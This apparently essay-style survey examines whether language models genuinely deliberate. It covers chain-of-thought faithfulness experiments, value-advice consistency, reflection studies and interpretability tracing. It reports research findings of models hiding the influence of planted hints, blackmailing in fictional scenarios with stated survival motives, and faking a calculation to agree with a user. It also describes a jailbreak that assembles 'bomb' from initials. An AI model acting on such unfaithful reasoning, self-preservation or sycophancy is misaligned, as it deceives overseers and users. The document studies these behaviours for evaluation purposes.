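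The difference between the two changes is

$$(40-70)-(68-70)=-28.$$

This difference would be zero for a scorer that gave each fact a fixed weight and added the weights, because an overrun would reduce support for the project by the same amount whoever paid for it. The weight the model gives one fact therefore depends on another, as it would for a sensible councillor. The drops are easier to compare because both rows start at 70. If one had started at 98, even a fixed-weight scorer might have shown unequal drops, because the same change in total weight moves a percentage less near the top of the scale.

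Imitation could explain this result too. Newspapers often complain about overruns that taxpayers pay for, but seldom about those a company has to absorb. So the researcher might specify that the firm pays, but that it is nearly bankrupt and the council has guaranteed its debts. If the overrun again makes a difference of about 30 points, the model has worked out who would really pay. If it still makes a difference of only two, the model was probably responding to the words "private firm". A model that has learnt enough patterns might happen to have one that fits any single case, so she would need to test many such cases, on different topics.

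To test revisability, she can vary when the model learns that ambulances use the bridge. In the first version, the question includes this fact. In the second, the user raises it as an objection after the model has answered. The model has the same facts by the end of both versions, so its final recommendations should be similar. If it recommends closure 55 times in the first version but only 20 times in the second, the difference of 35 came from the user objecting, not from the fact about ambulances.

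### Evidence with a known correct weight

The bridge is a difficult test of weighing because nobody can say exactly how much the ambulances ought to count. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that avoids this problem, because probability theory determines the right weights. The player has four buttons, and each press produces a red or a green light. One button gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. The game blocks some buttons on some rounds.

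Each button starts with a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. If button A gives red, its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+3\times 0.5}=0.375.$$

A second red raises the probability that button A is the biased one to about 0.52. A green after that lowers it to about 0.18, below its starting value, because the biased button rarely gives green. A player who just counted the lights, two reds against one green, would favour button A and probably be wrong.

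Guiomar and colleagues separate gathering evidence from using it by comparing three win rates: a perfect player's, a perfect reasoner's given the actual player's presses, and the actual player's. The gap between the first two shows how much poor gathering lowers the win rate, and the gap between the last two shows how much poor use of the evidence lowers it.

A perfect player wins 67.8% of games on average. The 46 people who completed all their games won about 61%, roughly the same as the best models. In the eight models that played both with and without extended reasoning, it reduced losses from using evidence poorly by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from gathering it poorly by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning used the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse at gathering it, although in one case the difference was not statistically significant.

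Longer games provide more evidence, so a player whose answer depends on the evidence should win them more often. With extended reasoning, the models' success rate rose by an average of 40 points between the shortest games and the longest. Models that wrote a short chain of thought gained about 11 points, and models that had to answer with a single token gained about 3. Answers given after extended reasoning clearly depended on the extra evidence, while single-token answers hardly did. The study also bears on support, because the researchers compared each player's use of the lights with what the lights implied.

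The game doesn't test the kind of integration in the cost overrun example. An ideal player can keep a running score for each button, adding a fixed amount for every red light and subtracting a larger fixed amount for every green one, because the meaning of one light never depends on another. The rules also make the problem easy to turn into arithmetic, whereas a council has no such rules for comparing lost trade with the risk of a collapse. Samples of the models' reasoning suggest that they combined the evidence explicitly.

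### Stated values and actual advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models' advice matches their stated values. In each of 4,941 situations where somebody asks for guidance, the model first labelled whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten basic values, such as security and achievement. It then advised the person, either directly or after writing four steps of reasoning. Other language models identified the values in the advice, and their labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

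The scores below come from 500 of the situations. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

In three of the four models, reasoning made the advice match the stated values slightly less well. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that the model appears to reason from principles but its behaviour doesn't follow them.

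That name is stronger than the scores justify. Suppose a woman says that both achievement and health matter, and then advises an exhausted friend to turn down a promotion. Her advice goes against achievement, but she hasn't contradicted herself, because she has decided that health matters more in this case. The models rated each value separately but had to choose between values when giving advice, so real weighing could also lower their scores. The scoring also counts advice as neutral towards any value it doesn't mention, so advice could lose marks just by being brief.

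The same ambiguity affects the finding that GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may favour socially acceptable answers, but the model would also leave out a value it had considered and found less important. A better test would make achievement matter more, for instance by making this the friend's last chance of promotion, and check whether the advice changed. The study is more useful as evidence about commitment. A council shouldn't assume that a model's advice will follow the values it has just endorsed.

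### Whether reflection corrects mistakes

A reasoner who is open to reasons should do better after working out what was wrong with her first attempt. To test this in *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to produce trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The models were not allowed to copy questions from the published test that includes this one. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote advice to itself and tried again.

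At first, 23% of the questions were valid. After reflection, the figure was 44%, which looks like a large improvement. But a second attempt would produce some valid questions even if the reflection were useless. These figures imply that about

$$\frac{0.441-0.230}{1-0.230}\approx 27\%$$

of the failed questions succeeded on the second attempt, which is not much better than the 23% that succeeded on the first. Simply telling the models to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Advice that explained the failure did somewhat better, so reflection may have contributed something.

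When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. Some kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%, so the models repeated their mistakes about ten percentage points more often than chance predicts.

In one case that may show what went wrong, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrongly wrote that it was not in the published test. On the second attempt, the model gave the same justification and chose the same riddle. Its reasoning included the rule against copying, but it copied anyway. Ignorance might explain the mistake, since someone who sincerely believed that the riddle was new would have done the same. Weatherhead and colleagues think it doesn't, because models can list the original questions when asked.

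The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The comparison with a plain second attempt is still worth copying, because without it researchers could easily mistake an improvement after reflection for the effect of a reason.

### Defending a verdict

Other tests assess the quality of a model's moral argument. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the method in *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), scores how well a model identifies, weights and combines the morally relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the standard. This comes closer to testing deliberation than checking whether the verdict is acceptable, because a model that overlooks an important feature has probably failed to consider it. But the clerk who wanted a quiet street could also get full marks, because he set out every consideration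 fairly and weighted them all sensibly. A tester would still have to change the case to find out whether the stated weights decided the verdict.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) reports on twelve leading models that had to apply a moral principle to a situation and lay out the steps. They scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that the required format and the way the task was framed caused much of this.

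Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well nine models could defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas that had no clearly right answer. Another model identified the type of argument in each response and asked the standard critical questions for that type. If a model had argued from consequences, for example, it might have to say how likely those consequences were. Two language models then scored each defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

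Most of the models did well. Their answers were almost never irrelevant, and they contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2% of the scored defences. The judges found at least one outright failure in 18% of the defences, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of these. When a defence was weak, it was usually because the model hedged its claims under questioning until they no longer sufficiently supported the verdict.

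Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is wrong, at least for these dilemmas. That form predicts that an imitation of reasoning will collapse when somebody challenges its individual steps. The result refutes that prediction, but the prediction was probably too strong, because a barrister can answer questions about her client's case without believing it. The critical questions in the test come from a well-known theory of argument, so a model may have learnt what good answers to them look like. The test also never changes the dilemma, so it can't show whether the verdict would have changed with the reasons.

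Some of the results suggest that defending a verdict and reaching it are different skills. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could analyse used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Henselmans and colleagues also report that the same models fail coherence tests when they have to act on moral verdicts, and infer that a model can be good at defending a verdict without being able to keep its verdicts consistent.

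Hedging isn't always a fault, either. If a critical question raises something the model hadn't considered, the model may be right to weaken its claim, yet it could then score lower than a model that defended a bad one. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate justified from unjustified qualification. A researcher could separate them by asking some questions that expose a real weakness and others that only sound challenging, then checking whether the model qualifies its claims more after the first kind.

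### The argument that models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues think that such tests will not turn up any real inference in language models. They begin with an argument that models do not think at all, which Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang published in 2024 and called the argument from rationality:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
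3. So language models do not think.

A thinker is rational in this sense if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises support the conclusions. Stoljar and Zhang defend the first premise by imagining a supposed thinker whose beliefs never follow from its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it doesn't think than that it thinks so irrationally. They defend the second by arguing that a model's premises would only ever be about patterns among words, which don't support conclusions about bridges or hospitals.

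Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. An irrational thinker has to make bad inferences, and a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a wrong step in a pupil's algebra doesn't conclude that the pupil took no step. So if models were irrational, they would be thinking. This seems right, although Stoljar and Zhang could still ask what reason we would have to attribute inferences to something that never got one right.

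Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that models may instead be *arational*, meaning that their thoughts, if they have any, follow one another by association and are neither rational nor irrational. They illustrate association with lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye. If you eat it and then get sick, its smell will make you feel sick in future. Learning that somebody had poisoned the fish, and that the lutefisk itself was harmless, won't stop the nausea.

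Two things can weaken an association. Extinction presents one half of the pair repeatedly without the other, as when a dog hears a bell again and again without getting any food. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to it, as when an electric collar gives a dog a shock every time it tries to leave the yard. Their main argument is:

1. If extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, and rational intervention cannot, the transition is probably associative.
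2. Extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a language model's mental transitions.
3. So a language model's mental transitions are probably associative.

The argument assumes that models have mental states, so the conclusion is only that *if* they think, they probably do so by association.

Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through the ways people change a model's behaviour. They imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link fades. They regard this as extinction. Their example of counterconditioning is a model that tells users they have asked a stupid question, and stops after human raters give such replies low scores. Developers can also raise the temperature,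 a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, but this affects every output, so Gottlieb and colleagues don't count it as a direct change to any particular transition.

These comparisons describe how training changes a model, but they don't show what the model has learnt. The girl whose coach praised her good chess moves learnt to notice threats. But her coach could also explain a mistake to her, which nobody can do with the dog. The argument therefore depends on whether explaining something to a model can change its conclusions.

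### Whether conversation can influence a model rationally

Gottlieb and colleagues agree that conversation is the hardest case for them. If a prompt says that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. They accept that this looks like learning, and that it doesn't look much like association. But they argue that it isn't rational influence, for the following reasons:

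1. A consideration can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights.
3. A conversation doesn't change the weights.
4. So nothing that a user says in a conversation can become the model's reason.

They also consider whether a message could influence a model rationally by directing its attention. But on the account of attention they use, attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, and whether models make inferences is the question in dispute.

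The second step is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves say that thoughts include passing judgements as well as lasting beliefs. A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its internal activity changes with every message, and a passing judgement could consist in that activity. Suppose the lighthouse keeper with the failing memory decides to retire because of a letter about her pension, and has forgotten the letter by morning. Its contents were still her reason for deciding to retire. Gottlieb and colleagues might reply that her short-lived state is a belief and the model's isn't. They would need a separate argument for that, because frozen weights don't establish it.

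The main argument also has a gap. Its second premise is that extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a model's transitions, yet Gottlieb and colleagues say that conversation seems to be neither. If a message can directly change a transition, the premise is false as they state it, even if the change isn't rational. So they have to maintain that messages don't change the transitions at all.

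A message only gives the model a new starting point. A user who mentions the ambulances gets different advice, but in the next conversation the model will recommend closing the bridge just as before. Critics could raise this as an objection, but reasons usually affect people in the same way. A councillor who learns about the ambulances changes her mind about this bridge without changing how she thinks about bridges in general. She would still recommend closing another unsafe bridge that no ambulance used.

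The experiment by Guiomar and colleagues is also hard for them to explain. Each light was a new piece of evidence, and the models' weights didn't change during a game. Several models still drew conclusions from the lights about as well as people did, whereas an acquired disgust for lutefisk doesn't respond to evidence in that way.

Still, a change of mind in conversation can have nothing to do with reasons, as Lee's experiment showed. A researcher could measure how much of a change is due to the reason given by comparing three messages in the same tone. Suppose a model recommends closing the bridge in 70 of 100 conversations before the user replies.

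| The user's reply (invented numbers) | Closures if the model responds to the reason | Closures if it merely gives way |
|---|---|---|
| "Ambulances need the bridge to reach the hospital." | 30 | 30 |
| "The ambulance museum sells postcards of the bridge." | 67 | 34 |
| "Are you sure?" | 65 | 33 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a researcher who tried only the real reason could not tell the two cases apart. In the first column, the model changes its recommendation much more when the reply contains a good reason. In the second, almost any reply has the same effect, so it would be fair to say the conversation did not influence the model rationally.

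Gottlieb and colleagues say that to know whether a message influences a model rationally, we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences. This comparison avoids that requirement because we only have to agree in advance which reply contains a good reason.

A defender of the associative view could say that the words "ambulance" and "hospital" together are strongly associated with keeping roads open. The researcher could test this by having the user add that the hospital moved to the near bank last week. If the model went back to recommending closure, a single sentence would have undone the effect of the earlier one, whereas extinction of an association normally takes many repetitions. Buckner might already accept this as inference, but philosophers who think inference requires a logical rule, or the thought that the reasons support the conclusion, would still want more evidence.

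## Testing whether the written reasoning decides the answer

A reasoning model may write pages of what looks like deliberation about the bridge before it answers the resident. Those pages may not decide the answer, just as the clerk's memo didn't decide his, since he wrote it months after making up his mind. To find out whether a chain of thought decides the answer, researchers check what it leaves out, or alter it and see whether the answer changes.

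A text can affect the answer without being faithful, that is, without reporting what produced the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that the mayor favours closure. This might lead the model to write a one-sided account of the cracks that leaves out the mayor's view, and that account might then lead it to recommend closure.

The main tests date from 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that a suggested answer in the prompt could influence a model even when its chain of thought never mentioned the suggestion. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. They found that the written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% on school science questions.

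### Planting a hint

A researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Chen and colleagues did this with two models and six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions, in 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and the training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did.

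Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, the overall rates of acknowledgement differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap between 40% and 90% is too large for the choice of method to explain. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who read only the answers would usually not learn about the hint.

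The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model says yes when asked whether the old bridge is longer than the new one, and yes again when asked whether the new one is longer, its stated reasons can't explain both answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

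Text that omits a hint may still have contributed to the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of the chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, letting it finish 100 times from each point. The model gave the professor's answer more often as it received more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. So the hint had worked at least partly through the text, by influencing many small choices about which facts to bring up and when to double-check. For example, the model wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had received a hint.

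*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests replaces each chain of thought that failed the hint test with three dots, and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. This seems generous, because a changed answer shows only that the text affected the answer, not that it reported the causes correctly.

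### Cutting the text short

Another test is to make the model answer before it writes any reasoning, then interrupt it after each sentence and make it answer again. If the answer is always the same, the written reasoning apparently did not change it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on several open models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). The table gives the share of questions on which the answer never changed.

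| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 19.4% | 9.9% |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions overall. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The paper's title describes tool choice well, but on mathematics problems the model usually changed its answer as it wrote.

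Qwen3-4B also wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change of answer. Some of this text may have been checking, which would have changed the answer only if it had found a mistake. Datta and colleagues could save about 500 tokens per question by stopping the model early, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the further writing seldom corrected a mistake.

Whether the written reasoning decides the answer seems to depend heavily on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of questions, one mostly requiring recall and the other requiring graduate-level science. At each point in the text, they measured how well a probe could predict the model's final answer from its internal activity, and how well another language model could predict it from the text alone. They then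 compared the rates at which the two predictions improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. On the recall questions, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, while the text continued as if the answer were still undecided. On the science questions, both predictions started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the model needed the text to reach its answer. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less strongly, with differences of 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

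Smaller models give a similar result. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict five models' answers from their activations before they began to reason. Given one question that a model would go on to answer yes and one that it would answer no, a probe could distinguish them more than 90% of the time on most tasks, but only 69–88% of the time on logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task on which chain of thought helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of the problems right without it and 89.6% with it.

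None of these experiments used an open policy question. The nearest case may be a model's decision to comply with or refuse a request, which calls for judgement rather than calculation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that even a very short opening usually set the direction of such decisions, and that later reasoning rarely changed it. The same could easily be true of a recommendation about the bridge, because a model can produce one without working anything out in writing.

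### Inserting an error

If the text decides the answer, a mistake in it should change the answer. In a multiple-choice example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of the inhabitants of an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%, which is 24% of 30%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of the 7.2% it had chosen before.

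A model might also change its answer simply because the text was disturbed. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) checks for this by changing an intermediate value, having a program work out which answer should now follow, and testing whether the model gives that answer. It also makes a separate edit that keeps the meaning, as a placebo. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses small changes to numbers to separate steps that affect the answer from "decorative" steps that hardly affect it.

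Even with a placebo, the test can overstate the text's importance. Cox and colleagues replaced some chains of thought with dots and others with misleading arguments. The dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history, misleading arguments changed more than half of every model's answers. The models followed bad arguments even though they hadn't needed an argument to reach their original answers, so a changed answer doesn't show that a model normally relies on its written reasoning.

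The test can also understate how much the text matters. Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from threatening people in fictional scenarios by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into their reasoning. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the threats. A handwritten sentence often fits badly with the text around it, and the model tends to ignore it or quickly override it.

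Researchers can also change the decision and see how the written reasoning changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, altered two models' internal activity to make them more or less inclined to use a software tool. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one case, the user said "play Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model wrote that it couldn't play songs. After the alteration, it still noted this problem, but then gave reasons for setting the volume to 100. In similar experiments by Cox and colleagues, a model supported its new answer with the false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. These results show that a chain of thought *can* rationalise a decision made elsewhere, but not how often this happens without interference.

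### Resampling a single sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the effect of one sentence at a time. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front of the whole number doesn't count, so the answer is 19. A small DeepSeek model at first headed for 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal form and then to binary. The effect of that sentence can be measured in four steps:

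1. Keep the first 12 sentences and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new thirteenth sentence each time.
2. Discard the continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
3. Keep the first 13 sentences, including the original thirteenth, and let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers with and without the original sentence.

If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share with it, the importance of the sentence is

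$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. For example, if there were only two possible answers and a sentence raised the share of right ones from 40% to 90%, its importance would be

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75.$$

If it raised the share from 88% to 90%, its importance would be only about 0.002.

In the binary problem, the model's chance of being right fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth and rose sharply with the thirteenth. The model then calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal and has 19 binary digits. It noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and eventually found the mistake about the leading zero. Cutting the text short after the thirteenth sentence would not have shown that sentence's importance, because a model that has to answer there hasn't yet done the conversion.

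Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains of thought on ten problems and found that sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. They had chosen problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, which left room for a single sentence to change the answer. On a question that the model nearly always answers the same way, most sentences would probably have a measured effect close to zero.

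The method can also test stated reasons. In one of the scenarios that Macar and colleagues used, models sometimes resorted to blackmail and wrote apparent motives such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences, resampling repeatedly if the same idea came back later, and found that they had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The stated motive is therefore probably a poor explanation of why the models acted.

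The same team's study of job applications involves something closer to weighing reasons. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The considerations the model wrote down influenced its decisions. For example, sentences that called a candidate overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards no. The name, which the text hardly ever mentioned, affected which considerations the model wrote about, and this helped to explain the bias in its decisions.

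### Unfaithful text and hidden deliberation

If such tests show that the model's pages about the bridge had no effect on its recommendation, the model may still have deliberated, because the weighing could have happened outside the written text. A judge may think a case through on a long walk and then write a conventional opinion that leaves out what persuaded her. Similarly, a model processes the whole question before it writes its first word, and it might compare the cracks with the detour then. If a probe can predict the answer at that stage, the model is already leaning one way, but the probe doesn't show whether the model weighed anything or merely followed a habit.

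A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how much it can deliberate without writing. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of dots to test whether extra tokens help even when they carry no information, and accuracy did not improve. Newer models may make better use of such tokens, but if a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, its answer is unlikely to come from hidden deliberation alone. The bridge question may not need many steps, so more of the weighing could go unwritten. Detecting it would take evidence from inside the model, such as from tracing its circuits.

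### Influential text and missing reasons

Even if a model's text decided its answer, the model may not have taken everything into account. Suppose its chain of thought says that the deck is cracked, that a cracked deck could give way under a lorry, that a collapse could kill people, and that the council should therefore close the bridge. Replacing any of these sentences might change the recommendation, which would show that the text decided the answer. But the model would still have ignored the ambulances, the detour and the shops.

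Adding the missing considerations to the text wouldn't be enough either, because the model might list them and then decide by the cracks alone. Even if each sentence had some effect, the model might give every consideration a fixed weight. To rule that out, a researcher would have to replace two sentences separately and then together, as one can with two facts in the question. The study of job applications can't show integration, because it averages the effect of each kind of sentence over many texts.

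In the binary problem, the model did compare two lines of thought and work out why they disagreed. This is some evidence that a chain of thought can bring separate results together. But one of the two results was a mistake, so the model could discard it. A council, by contrast, has to give some weight to both the risk of collapse and the needs of the ambulances, because both are real.

### How well people report their own reasons

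People's accounts of their reasons are often wrong too. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences they believed they had noticed.

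Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked them to choose one face from each pair. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces and asked participants to explain a choice they hadn't made. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu found it in a task much like rating chatbot answers, where 50 people noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after a swap, praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate".

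People may notice more than they say at first. In a replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 participants pointed out 16.9% of 160 swaps straight away. Twelve participants had noticed at least one swap, and another 12 reported one when the experimenters later asked about problems. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports changes in pupil size which also suggest that many participants detect swaps without mentioning them. Detection also varied with the material in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, where participants detected 34.4% of swaps between neutral faces and 17.8% between sad ones.

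Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred a response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But the models had an advantage over the people, because the conversation still contained their original choice and their reasons for it. When it contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still corrected the error almost every time. So some models' apparent knowledge of their own preferences depended on their earlier reasons being in the conversation.

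These experiments are a reason to trust people's own reports less, not to hold models to a lower standard. Deliberating requires a conclusion that depends on the considerations because of what they support, but it doesn't require an accurate account afterwards. A juror who weighed the evidence has deliberated even if she later misremembers which witness persuaded her, and it would be unfair to demand more of a model. But the people who chose stockings by their position were not weighing anything relevant, whatever they said about the fabric. Comparing a model to them therefore doesn't show that it deliberates when it picks an answer because a professor supposedly favours it.

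These results also don't justify conclusions about every human decision. The stockings were identical, and little depended on which face people chose. Wu notes that people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in experiments on moral and political attitudes. Someone who has spent a month deciding between two jobs may know her reasons even better.

The people in these experiments also explained their choices afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, like working out a sum on paper. The stockings experiment is more like the resident asking the model, a few messages later, why it recommended closing the bridge. The model then writes a new explanation, which can't have influenced the recommendation and may be wrong even if the chain of thought was faithful.

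## What evidence from inside the model can add

A model might weigh the case for closing the bridge before it writes a word, or it might write a careful comparison that has no effect on its recommendation. Researchers look for weighing that the text doesn't show by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes in a series of steps called layers as it processes a text. Anyone with access to the model can record all of these numbers, but it is much harder to work out what they represent and whether the model uses them.

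### Reading a representation and changing it

Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". To choose correctly, it needs the information that the subject is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. As Millière and Buckner explain, a researcher can record the model's activations for many such sentences and train a probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain this information.

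The model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, a probe might find the length of the detour even if the model's recommendation didn't depend on it. To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, a researcher removes that information, leaves everything else as intact as she can, and checks whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb. In a 2022 study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing this information made models worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

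Researchers have also intervened on Othello-GPT, the board-game model whose activations reveal the state of the board. When they altered the activations to "flip" a square, the model's next moves fitted the altered board, so it was using the board state in its activations to choose moves.

Interventions can also help explain mistakes. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe may show that it represented the subject as plural. If changing the activations to represent a singular subject corrects the verb, the plural representation probably caused the mistake. In the bridge example, this method could distinguish a model that misread the sentence about ambulances from one that read it correctly but gave it no weight.

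### Tracing an inference

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced chains of steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Single units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They drew a graph of which features influenced which for a given prompt, then tested it by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

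In one test, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", although a shortcut also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Its original answer had therefore depended on a step that never appeared in the text, rather than just on the two cities often appearing together.

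The same method distinguished two calculations that looked alike in writing. In one, Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it taking the square root of 64. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by five.

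Changing the user's suggestion would also have exposed the problem. When Lindsey and colleagues did this, the cosine calculation always ended at the new suggestion, while the square root stayed correct. The trace showed how the suggestion affected the answer, and weakening the features for 4, 5 and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. But the trace didn't show why the model relied on the suggestion, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

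Another of their cases shows a model failing to bring information together. A user tried to get round Claude's safety training by asking it to join the initials of several words, which spelt "bomb", and explain how to make the result. According to the graph, separate processes each contributed letters, and the model didn't represent the whole word until it had written it. It had features for bombs and for a request for instructions, but apparently didn't connect them until it had written "To make a bomb". It refused at the start of the next sentence.

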